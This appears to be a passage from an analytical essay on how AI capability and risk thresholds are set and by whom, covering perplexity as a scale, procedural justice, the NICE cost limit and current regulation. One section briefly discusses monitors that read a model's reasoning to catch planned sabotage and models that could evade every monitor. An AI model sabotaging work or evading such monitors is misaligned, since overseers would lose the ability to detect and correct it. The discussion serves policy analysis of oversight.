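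The membership of standards committees gives this criticism some support. In AAMI's list of the working group that began the American adoption of ISO 14971, most members come from device manufacturers, with some consultants and testing firms, a few academics, and officials from the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Defense. The list includes no patients' organisation, although the standard's introduction counts patients among the stakeholders. Manufacturers have good reason to be there because they know how devices fail, but they also pay for safety measures, while patients suffer most of the harm when a measure is missing.

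People who defend standards bodies can point to their expertise, speed and consistency. Few members of a parliament would know how to test an AI system for hidden faults. Before 1985, European lawmakers tried to write detailed product requirements into legislation, but this was so slow that they began stating general aims and leaving the details to standards. A common standard also stops the 27 EU countries from interpreting "acceptable" differently, and lets a supplier test its product once for all of them.

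Consistency is the best of these arguments, but it would apply equally if a parliament or regulator had chosen the common value. The argument from speed looks weaker after the missed deadline in 2025. The standards bodies' remedy gave more of the drafting to small groups, which is hard to combine with wider participation. Expertise is a good reason to let a committee decide how many applicants to test, but a much worse reason to let it decide how many women may lose a job because of the system.

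Defenders can add that the mandate is indirect. The Commission, which is accountable to the elected European Parliament, requests the standards and can decline to publish the reference to one that doesn't satisfy the request. Participation can also be broader than it was for the American medical committee. For example, ISO's committee on consumer policy helped write Guide 51. How much the Commission's review helps depends on whether the Commission can see the value judgements in a standard, which is difficult if they are spread through hundreds of pages of test procedures.

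Laux and his colleagues propose that standards require minimum testing, documentation and public reporting, so that the people affected locally can make the ethical decisions and suppliers are less free to make them alone. This suits a hiring system, where an employer, its staff and its applicants could discuss the reported gap. The proposal works much less well for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, because no local group could accept that risk on behalf of everyone else.

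### Perplexity as a common scale

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, on 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki argued for using perplexity, OpenAI's preferred measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common scale for the most advanced models. He argues that developers should agree on limits based partly on perplexity and promise not to cross a limit until they have met a specified safety milestone.

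A model reads text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every possible next token. The tester looks up the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Log-perplexity, the form in which OpenAI reports its scores, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

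If a model gives probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 per cent to the three tokens that come next, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3, or about 0.77. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 100 per cent would score zero.

OpenAI measures its models on its own internal code, which it keeps out of their training data. The table gives the published figures. The middle column converts each into the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

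| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with the score |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37 per cent | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40 per cent | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45 per cent | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47 per cent | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 50 to 51 per cent | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

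The scale has a practical advantage over most capability tests, because developers can forecast a model's score. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI did this with an earlier test on its internal code. OpenAI fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to smaller models, some trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. L is the model's final loss, which is the same as log-perplexity, C is the compute used in training, and the constant c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, and the prediction was very accurate. A developer could therefore often tell in advance that a planned model would cross a limit.

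### Why scores do not compare across developers

Developers divide text into tokens differently, and this alone can change a score. Suppose North's system splits a passage of 1,200 bytes into 300 tokens and South's splits it into 400. Both models give the whole passage the same probability, so each has a total loss of 240. North's log-perplexity is 240 / 300, or 0.80, and South's is 240 / 400, or 0.60. A limit of 0.70 would stop South and let North continue, although their models predict the passage equally well.

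Dividing the loss by the number of bytes removes this discrepancy. In the usual unit, both models score about 0.29 bits per byte. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, has suggested developers may need to report scores in this form. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two figures are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokens and test, but Suleyman calls this access a special case.

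Differences in training data are harder to correct for. A model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily being more capable at anything else. Pachocki accepts that OpenAI's code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 for this reason. A standards body could assemble a broader test, but it would have to decide how much code, biology and ordinary prose to include. It would also have to keep the text secret, because a developer could train on a published test and get a misleadingly low score.

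Even OpenAI's series may not be perfectly consistent. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures do not correct for a change in how OpenAI divided text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also mentions the possibility that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact, which he doubts but does not rule out.

A standards committee would have a fair chance of solving these problems. A more basic weakness is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses later training and, as Pachocki concedes, step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do.

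In OpenAI's figures, Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from reasoning. A limit based only on perplexity would have treated the two models almost alike. Adding other evaluations, as OpenAI proposes, would require a rule for weighing them. If a model has a safe perplexity but a worrying score on a hacking test, the committee has to decide which result prevails.

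### Where on the scale to put a limit

Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply, as Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports. With a perfect version of the scale, people could still defend different limits:

- One regulator might choose 0.76, because models at that level already solve problems that had defeated mathematicians, and Pachocki thinks a similar jump in AI research is possible as soon as 2027.
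- Another might choose 0.70, where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities to begin.
- A third might choose 0.73, to leave some room for error before that point.

More accurate measurement would not settle this disagreement. To turn a risk threshold into a perplexity limit, the regulators would need a model that estimates the probability of harm at each score, and no such model exists. Pachocki writes that nobody could have been confident in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and that he does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI can forecast its next model's score far better than the model's abilities.

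The size of the steps is also uncertain, because nobody knows the lowest achievable score, the constant c in the formula. If c is 0.6, lowering the score from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the remaining avoidable loss. If c is 0.3, the same step removes only about a sixth. Pachocki expects that near c, small improvements in the score will mean larger gains in intelligence, so the difference between a limit of 0.70 and one of 0.68 could be trivial or enormous.

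The milestone for going past the limit needs its own threshold. OpenAI wants it to focus on monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing. Pachocki's example is a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. A standard could define a test in which the monitor has to spot planned sabotage. Someone would then have to decide whether the monitor must catch 95 per cent of the plans or 99.9 per cent, which would let through one-fiftieth as many.

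OpenAI does not claim that the scale removes the need for judgement, and it leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Guide 51 similarly relies on the values of society, but neither text explains how society is to decide.

### Narrowing the range or hiding a choice

A standard narrows the defensible range when its measurements show that a value fails for a reason everyone can accept. If researchers showed that no model could score below 0.6, a limit of 0.55 would be indefensible because it would never apply. If they found that models at 0.72 could already evade every available monitor, a limit of 0.70 meant to prevent this evasion would come too late. A common scale also makes inconsistent limits easier to spot. North and South might each defend a limit of 0.70, and only converting both to bits per byte would show that South's was much stricter.

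A committee's agreement on a threshold is weak evidence that the threshold is better than nearby values. Developers gain from coordinating on any common limit, so a committee might agree on 0.70 even if 0.73 were no worse.

The choice of how much risk to accept is easy to miss when a standard includes it as part of a test method. In the earlier invented example, a committee that set the pass mark for hacking at 70 would be accepting a 1 in 4,000 yearly risk of disaster, whether or not it said so in the standard. Most readers would see only a test with a pass mark, and would credit the experts for their decision about risk because they had designed the test well, even though their expertise did not support that decision.

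The committee could avoid this by publishing the estimated risk at each possible pass mark, with the uncertainty, and leaving the mark itself blank or labelling it as provisional. It would still influence the result by choosing which marks to list and how to estimate the risks. But if the European standard on risk management included these estimates, the Commission would know how much risk it was accepting before it published the standard's reference in the Official Journal.

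## Whether a fair procedure can justify a value

A committee that publishes the risk at each possible pass mark, and leaves the mark itself blank, still needs someone to fill it in. If arguments about the number cannot single out one mark, perhaps a fair way of choosing can justify the result. That argument has four premises:

1. Several values of the threshold are defensible.
2. One value has to apply to everyone.
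3. Whoever sets the value owes a justification to the people who must live with it.
4. Reasons about the values themselves do not favour any one of them.

If all four are true, the justification has to come from how someone chose the value.

The argument's first premise is that a range of values is defensible, so anyone who believes there is one correct value will reject it. They may still want a fair procedure, but as a way to find that value.

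AI developers may not all need the same threshold, but there is a case for a common minimum that leaves them free to be stricter. Two makers of insulin pumps can use different limits, and patients can choose between them. But nobody can choose which developer's model a hacker uses against their hospital, so if each developer sets its own threshold, everyone is exposed to the risk that the laxest one accepts.

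Most people think they are owed a justification for rules that expose them to danger. Someone who judges rules only by their results may disagree, because a threshold that prevents disasters does so whether or not people have heard the reasons for it. But even that person has a practical reason to explain the threshold, since people are more likely to follow a rule they understand.

The last premise is the most doubtful. A tax deadline of 31 January needs no special procedure to justify it, and the same might be true of a threshold.

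Hardly anyone gains when the deadline is 31 January instead of the day before, but raising a hacking threshold from 60 to 70 saves developers money and exposes other people to more risk. Those people can accept that there has to be a line and still ask why it is at the end of the range that suits the developer. Telling them that any other number would be equally arbitrary doesn't answer their complaint, because they wouldn't have the same complaint about a threshold of 60. The procedural argument is therefore much stronger when the choice within the range benefits some people at others' expense, as it usually does for AI.

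### Rawls's three kinds of procedure

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls distinguishes three relations between a fair procedure and a fair result.

| Kind of procedural justice | Rawls's example | Is there a separate standard for the right result? | Does the procedure always reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Whoever cuts the cake takes the last slice | Yes, equal slices | Yes |
| Imperfect | A criminal trial | Yes, convicting only the guilty | No |
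| Pure | A series of fair bets | No | Any result is fair |

Perfect procedural justice fits the view that we know the right threshold, or can calculate it. If the cost formula is correct and everyone agrees on its inputs, calculating the threshold is a procedure that always gives the right answer, and it hardly matters who does it.

If a threshold has one correct value but nobody knows it, choosing the threshold is like holding a trial. A good procedure finds the correct value more often than a bad one, but it can still get it wrong, just as a fair trial can convict an innocent defendant. Choosing a threshold through a fair procedure therefore doesn't make it safe.

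On this view, one reason to involve many people is that their errors may cancel out. Suppose nine experts vote between two thresholds, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of recognising the better one. The majority will be right about 73 per cent of the time, which illustrates a result the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. But if each expert has a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 27 per cent of the time. The benefit shrinks if all nine rely on the same risk model, because they will tend to make the same mistake.

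Pure procedural justice fits the view that no value is better than any other. For example, if people bet freely and nobody cheats, the final distribution of money is fair whatever it is. By the same reasoning, a fair procedure could justify a threshold of 50 times the normal rate of progress, a conclusion that is hard to believe.

The range claim combines the last two kinds. People can get the limits of the defensible range wrong, as they can the verdict in a trial, but any value within those limits is acceptable if a fair procedure selects it, as with the result of a fair gamble. A procedure can therefore settle whether the threshold should be 1.5 or 3 if both are within the range, but even a unanimous vote for 50 would not make 50 defensible.

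Rawls adds that pure procedural justice requires people to actually carry out the procedure. A man can't take your money just because you would have lost it to him in a fair bet. Similarly, a developer can't defend a threshold of 3 by saying that a fair panel would have chosen it, because an equally fair panel might have chosen 1.5. But if there is one right value, a developer with strong evidence for it can defend it without a panel.

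### Why not toss a coin?

The philosopher David Estlund argues that we want a procedure to be both fair and likely to reach a good decision. Tossing a coin is perfectly fair between two options, yet few people would want to settle a country's laws that way. On his view, democratic decisions can have authority even when they are mistaken, much as a jury's verdict does. For that, the procedure must be fair and do better than chance, and all reasonable citizens must be able to accept the grounds for thinking that it does better.

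If a safety threshold has a range of defensible values and everyone agrees that 1.5 and 3 are both in it, a coin toss between them seems unobjectionable. But a regulator needs a better method than chance to find the range. If it drew lots among eight proposals and only three were defensible, it would have a five-in-eight chance of picking an indefensible one.

Jeremy Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999) suggests another reason to prefer a vote to a coin toss, that a vote gives weight to each person's opinion. If 90 people out of 100 favour 1.5, a coin toss will still go against them half the time. This reason explains the dislike of coin tosses without assuming that voters are good at finding the truth, so it weakens Estlund's inference. It also holds when neither value is better than the other.

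Estlund's account depends on actual procedures selecting correct policies more often than chance would. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that real democratic procedures do no better than chance. That is hard to test without an agreed list of correct policies, but there is more evidence on whether democracies avoid terrible ones. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press had suffered a major famine. Democracies also tend to be richer, which explains part of this. But if they are good at avoiding disasters and only average at choosing among tolerable options, they can do much of what the range claim requires.

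### Accountability for reasonableness

Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, developed an influential account of fair procedure in the late 1990s. They were studying how health insurers decide which treatments not to cover. People disagree about the principles for such decisions, and the principles they do share are too general to settle particular cases. Daniels and Sabin therefore proposed four conditions for a fair process, which they call accountability for reasonableness:

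- **Publicity:** decision-makers publish their decisions and their reasons.
- **Relevance:** the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting varied needs with limited resources.
- **Revision and appeals:** people can challenge a decision, and decision-makers can change it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- **Enforcement:** a regulator, or some other reliable arrangement, ensures that decision-makers meet the other conditions.

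None of these four conditions requires a vote, so an unelected committee can meet them all. An elected government fails the publicity condition if it keeps its reasons secret.

The publicity condition would require an AI developer to explain why its threshold is 2 and what it expects to happen at 1.5 and at 3. The relevance condition would exclude some reasons, such as the company's next model crossing a stricter threshold. But the developer could not use it to choose among the remaining reasons, such as those of the epidemiologist and the doctor in the earlier example.

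### The price of a year of healthy life

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments to fund. It has cited accountability for reasonableness as a model for its procedures. NICE measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of perfect health, or an equivalent combination of length and quality of life. A drug that gives patients four more years at half of full health provides two QALYs. If it costs £50,000 more than current care, it costs £25,000 per QALY.

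For more than 20 years NICE considered a treatment good value if it cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. The limit was a range because NICE's committees also used their judgement about each treatment and, like the band in British nuclear regulation, it was not a range of defensible limits. NICE uses a much higher limit, £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, for treatments of ultra-rare diseases.

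The original range came from judgement, partly because nobody then had evidence about what other patients lose when the NHS pays for a new drug (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026, *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*). Later studies estimated that existing NHS care produces a QALY for about £13,000. At that rate, a drug that costs £30,000 per QALY takes about 2.3 QALYs from other patients for each one it provides.

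On 1 December 2025 the government announced that it would raise the limit to between £25,000 and £35,000 (NICE, 2025). At £35,000, other patients lose about 2.7 QALYs for each QALY gained. The rise was part of a trade agreement under which the United States promised not to impose tariffs on British medicines for at least three years. The science ministry confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the deal commits the government to the new range (DSIT, 2026).

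Ministers made this decision before they had the power to impose it. At the time, only NICE's board could change the limit, according to The Pharmacist's *Ministers to be granted power to set NICE cost thresholds*. On 9 December the government opened a five-week consultation on the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2025), which proposed to let ministers set the limit. The new regulations took effect on 24 March 2026, and the limit changed a week later.

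The consultation asked whether ministers should have the power, not whether the limit should rise. The Department of Health and Social Care's response, *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), reports that 76 per cent of the 203 replies opposed ending NICE's duty to consult on changes that follow from a minister's order. The department ended the duty anyway, arguing that the limit is a matter of public policy for the elected government, so NICE could not meaningfully consult on it.

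### Testing the new limit against the four conditions

The UK government published the number and its general reasons, which *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes* (2026) gives as better access to treatments, investment in the drug industry and tariff-free exports. But a health minister refused to give the Health and Social Care Committee the impact assessment or the modelling behind the change. Gill (2026), in *Prescription Drugs*, calls information in the assessment "commercially sensitive". In September the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, to investigate the deal, according to pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS*. Without the modelling, outsiders can't check why the upper limit is £35,000 and not £32,000 or £40,000. *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold*,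 from the health economics research group OHE, calls the rise a step in the right direction but says a more transparent and systematic approach is needed.

Relevance is harder to judge. Access to medicines is clearly relevant to a limit on medicine prices. Avoiding tariffs is a trade-policy reason, and Vallejo-Torres and colleagues object that neither the government's evidence nor its argument shows that the NHS now gives up less when it buys a new drug. The government can reply that medicine exports to the United States are worth at least £5 billion a year and help pay for the NHS. A fair-minded patient could accept that as relevant, but would want to know whether the gain exceeds the loss to other patients. To judge that, the patient would need to see the unpublished assessment.

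The old procedure was not good at revising the range either. The estimate of £13,000 dates from 2015, and NICE did not lower its range in the following decade. Under the new rules, people have fewer formal ways to object to a change. In New Statesman's *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare* (2026), campaigners announced the first step of a legal challenge in May, but English courts usually decide whether a minister acted lawfully, not whether a number is the best one.

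Enforcement depends largely on Parliament. A House of Lords committee asked why the government had introduced the power through secondary legislation, which ministers make under an existing Act with less scrutiny. Pharmacy Business' *House of Lords raises concern over UK-US pharma deal terms* (2026) reports that the committee also asked why a deal of this scale was a non-binding memorandum rather than a treaty.

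The new procedure meets Daniels and Sabin's conditions less well than the old one, but it gives more control to elected politicians. This is a procedural advantage because voters can remove ministers but not NICE's board. NICE's chief executive, Samantha Roberts, said it was right for the government to decide on health spending in a tax-funded service.

Bargaining power also affected the result, because the United States could threaten tariffs and drug companies could threaten to invest elsewhere. The patients who gain are easy to identify. *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports an estimate by the industry's trade body, and pharmaphorum describes a breast cancer drug that became available after a two-year delay. Other patients will wait longer for a scan or an operation, and most will never connect this with the price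 of a drug. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite an estimate that spending another £1 billion a year on new medicines would lead to about 4,500 additional deaths a year, if the money came from other NHS care. AI companies can also threaten to move their investment, and nobody can identify in advance the people a lax safety threshold would harm.

A better procedure would not have been enough to justify the new limit. If the purpose is to improve the population's health and the £13,000 estimate is roughly right, £25,000 to £35,000 is too high even if every patient in England had been consulted. A government that also wants to support the drug industry might defend a higher limit, but it would have to show that the benefit is worth the resulting loss of health. Nor does a poor procedure prove that a number is wrong, though it is a reason to distrust it.

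### Disagreement about the procedure

People who disagree about a threshold may also disagree about how to choose it. Waldron stresses that citizens dispute political procedures as well as questions of justice. If a procedure has to justify any value that people reasonably disagree about, then a disputed procedure seems to require a further procedure to justify it, and so on without end.

The choice of procedure can decide the result. Suppose seven regulators prefer thresholds of 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.

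| Rule | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The value with the most first choices | 1.5 |
| The middle value | 2 |
| The average | 2.14 |

The three regulators who prefer 1.5 have an obvious reason to favour the first rule. If all seven vote on which rule to use, they first need a rule for counting those votes.

One reply is that people have to stop somewhere and can stop at a procedure that is good enough. They can reject some procedures, such as letting a company choose its threshold in secret, without knowing which procedure is best. Several others may be acceptable, and using any of them is better than having no threshold. Countries already have legislatures and courts that most people accept, so they rarely have to create a procedure from scratch.

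This reply creates a problem for the procedural argument. If we can justify a procedure by saying that it is one of several good ones and that we need to use one, we should be able to justify a threshold the same way, which would make the procedure unnecessary.

The two cases are alike only if nobody can predict whom the choice will favour. A developer that picks a value from the range usually knows how much it will save. Voters who adopt a rule for many future decisions know much less about which of those decisions they will win, so they find it harder to choose a rule for selfish reasons. The seven regulators lack this protection because they already know everyone's preferred threshold. This is a reason to agree on the procedure before anyone knows which value it will produce.

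Waldron responds by defending majority voting, because people who disagree still need to act together and a vote treats their opinions equally. This argument helps within one country but gives less guidance about AI risks that cross borders, where people first have to decide who gets a vote.

### The cost of waiting for a better decision

The danger continues during consultation. In the earlier safeguards example, a threshold of 0.0005 loses $25 million a year per model compared with the best value, and having no safeguards loses $225 million. Suppose a regulator can adopt 0.0005 today, or consult for a year with no threshold in force and then adopt the best value. The year of waiting costs an extra $200 million per model, and the better threshold saves $25 million a year after that, so recovering the cost of waiting takes eight more years. If the regulator's first guess had been 0.0003,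 which loses only $1 million a year, recovering that cost would take 224 years.

The regulator can avoid most of this loss by adopting 0.0005 provisionally and consulting while it is in force. But a provisional threshold may become permanent if nobody revisits it. An expiry date would help, provided that a stricter threshold takes effect if the regulator misses the date.

Participation may also fail to improve the decision. The consultation on NICE delayed the change by at most a few weeks and did not alter the proposals. The government had already promised the new limit to the United States. The respondents were also not a cross-section of the public. Of the 203, only 47 were individuals giving a personal view and 76 were organisations, many of them businesses. People are most likely to answer a consultation if they already know they have something to gain or lose, so consultations leave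 out most of the people a higher limit would harm.

### What public opinion about AI risk can justify

A survey with a random sample can reach people who would never answer a consultation, but its questions have to be about the right thing. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed AI experts and registered voters in the United States. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction "in the next decade or two", using a slider that started at 0 and ran to 100 per cent in steps of one percentage point. They also said whether AI progress should accelerate, stay at its current rate, slow down or pause indefinitely, and whether companies, national governments or international bodies should manage most of the risk.

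The extinction question measures how likely people think extinction is, not how much risk they would accept. Someone who answers 5 per cent may find that risk intolerable, or may think the benefits of AI justify it. The slider is also too coarse for small risks. A yearly risk of 1 in 4,000 adds up to about 0.25 per cent over ten years, but a respondent who estimated that risk would have to answer 0 or 1 per cent. The question about the pace of progress does concern values, but a preference for slower progress does not provide a number for a threshold.

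A question about acceptable risk would have to specify the benefit, the period and who is exposed. For example, a survey could describe an AI system that saves 1,000 lives a year and ask respondents for the highest yearly chance they would accept of an accident that kills 100,000 people. If every death counts equally, the break-even chance is 1 in 100. Someone who answers 1 in 10,000 either gives a death in the accident 100 times as much weight as a life saved or is allowing for doubts about the figures.

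Such answers are unreliable because people find small probabilities hard to compare. In a 1999 review, James Hammitt and John Graham found that the amount people say they would pay to reduce a risk usually rises much less than proportionally with the size of the reduction. Even answers to simple questions can be misleading. When the Department of Health and Social Care asked whether the new ministerial power should be limited to NICE's standard limit, 57 per cent of respondents disagreed, some because they wanted ministers to have more power, but a considerable number because they wanted ministers to have none.

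Despite these problems, public answers can supply some of the values that a calculation needs. To compare illnesses, NICE already relies on surveys that ask thousands of members of the public how good or bad different states of health would be. Specialists then combine those judgements with evidence about what each treatment does. A regulator could similarly ask the public how much worse one huge disaster is than many small accidents, while risk analysts estimate the probabilities.

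Survey answers would not amount to consent, however. If 80 per cent of respondents accepted a yearly risk of 1 in 4,000, the other 20 per cent would face the same risk, as would people in countries where nobody was surveyed.

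## Who should set AI thresholds

Companies set most capability thresholds today, and the people who would be harmed if a threshold were too lax seldom have a say. One argument for changing this starts from the range claim:

1. Several values of the threshold are defensible.
2. Therefore a publicly accountable body should choose one of them.

The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from the premise. An architect can choose among several defensible door heights without holding a vote, and a company could likewise conclude from the same premise that it may choose the threshold itself, since no value within the range would be a mistake.

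Both arguments are incomplete. The company assumes that whoever is acting may choose freely among defensible options. That is a good rule for people whose choices mainly affect themselves, such as a climber choosing a route alone, but a climber roped to a stranger should not take the more dangerous route without asking.

The argument for a public body works if we add these premises:

- The choice of a value changes how much risk falls on people outside the company, who have not agreed to it.
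- The company gains from the laxer values.
- Nobody should decide alone how much risk to impose on others for their own gain if someone competent and less interested could decide.
- A public body is competent and less interested.

The last premise is about actual institutions, and it can be false. A legislature that depends on donations from AI companies, or an agency that can't hire anyone who understands the tests, might set worse thresholds than a careful company would.

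Companies can add arguments about knowledge and speed. In the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argues for binding regulation but accepts that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well. He also notes that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI changes greatly. A company can pause work on a model the same day its tests look worrying.

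Companies' advantages in knowledge and speed give only limited support to company control. A law can require developers to hand over their test results, which reduces the gap in knowledge. Speed matters most when a threshold turns out to be too lax, and a company can always adopt a stricter one without waiting for the law to change. Neither advantage is a reason to let a company loosen a threshold on its own authority.

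The claim that a range of thresholds is defensible contributes little to the repaired argument. Even if a threshold had exactly one right value, a company would still gain by setting it too high, and outsiders would still bear the risk. The range claim does weaken a rival claim, that experts should make the final choice because they know the right value.

### From a hidden value to expert control

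Someone who believes a threshold has one correct but unknown value may want experts to set it, because experts are the most likely to find that value. This argument also needs more premises.

Experts' knowledge would justify letting them set AI thresholds only if it made them better than other people at finding the right threshold. They are better at estimating how likely a model is to help an attacker, but the right threshold also depends on how to weigh deaths against lost research. Even if there is one correct way to weigh them, a virologist has no special skill at finding it.

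The public would also have to know which experts to trust. Amodei and Lifland both know the field well, yet they disagree about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. To choose between them, people would have to judge that question themselves, even though they were relying on experts to answer it.

Many of the best-informed experts work for AI companies, so knowledge and bias often come together. The earlier safeguards example, where the best threshold was 0.00025 and the average loss grew with the square of the error, shows how to weigh one against the other. Suppose a company knows the best threshold exactly but sets it twice as high because that suits the company. The loss is $25 million a year per model. If an independent agency knows less and might set either 0.00015 or 0.00035, the loss is only $4 million. But if the agency knows so little that it sets 0.00065, the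 loss is $64 million, and the company would have been the better choice.

Even an unbiased expert who is probably right needs some authority to decide for others. David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows better should therefore be in charge. A dietitian may know what her neighbour should eat, but she can't order him to eat it. A legislature can supply that authority by delegating a decision, as Congress did when it told the EPA to limit ozone. Someone who believes a threshold has one correct but hidden value can therefore support a public body staffed by experts, and many people who think a range of values is defensible want the same thing.

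### What experts said in 2024

In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues from the OECD, GovAI and the University of Oxford surveyed experts on who should set AI thresholds. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part. They rated their agreement with 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
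| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement that companies alone should set thresholds had the least support of any in the survey. This may be partly because respondents strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44).

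The survey's support for panels doesn't show how respondents would divide power within one. Its example of a panel included governments, companies, academics, civil society and people affected by the risk. A respondent could agree without deciding how many seats each group should have or who should prevail when the groups disagree. A panel on which companies held half the seats could choose a very different threshold from one on which they held a tenth.

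Respondents also distinguished between setting a threshold and advising on it. They wanted advice from academic institutions most (1.43) and from the general public least (0.66), with AI companies (1.12) and the people most affected (1.04) in between. Some warned that members of the public often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much.

Respondents wanted thresholds justified (1.42) but did not clearly favour one method for setting risk thresholds. Expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) had almost equal, moderate support. Respondents were neutral about using the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving (−0.02). These methods can produce different numbers, so a panel that followed the survey would still have to choose a method.

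The results are only a rough guide to expert opinion. The researchers invited 268 people from an OECD network and 111 others rather than a random sample, and fewer than 130 answered the questions about who should decide. About two-thirds of those who named their country were in the United States, Britain, France or Canada. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have implied that they are. The experts also answered before California and the EU introduced the arrangements described next.

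### Who decides under current and proposed rules

California's SB 53 lets developers set their own capability thresholds, but large developers must publish how they set them for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices because they have much of the relevant expertise. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. The report defends this approach as a way to gather evidence for later laws, because acting too early could entrench bad rules and waiting could expose people to serious risks.

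The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also lets them define their own thresholds, called risk tiers. A signatory normally states these as measurable capabilities, includes at least one tier that its model has not reached, and justifies how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. One developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), for example, sets out tiers, the safeguards for each, and how the company judges acceptability. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, state bills in New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts share core priorities with SB 53 and international rules, especially published safety frameworks.

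President Trump's Executive Order 14409 gives the decision to security officials. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of testing models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

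Under the order, the director of the NSA makes "such a determination", which could mean choosing the threshold, deciding whether a model has crossed it, or both. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* takes it to mean the decision about an individual model. On any reading, the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) emphasises.

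In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposes a standards body instead. He models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "Frontier-class". The industry would probably provide most of its funding. Developers would submit their models voluntarily at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States.

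Amodei's proposal gives more power to the government. A qualified outside body would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed "unacceptable risks", but Amodei does not say how much risk is unacceptable or how much compute should trigger the tests. Common Dreams reports that in November he added a waiting period and thresholds that a company would have to meet before advancing further. He wants these rules to be federal, with states largely free to adopt stronger ones.

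OpenAI wants developers to share capability thresholds but writes that "society must answer" how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. A legislature, an international body or a referendum could each be said to represent society, and they might produce different answers. Until someone establishes which of them decides, developers will decide through what they build.

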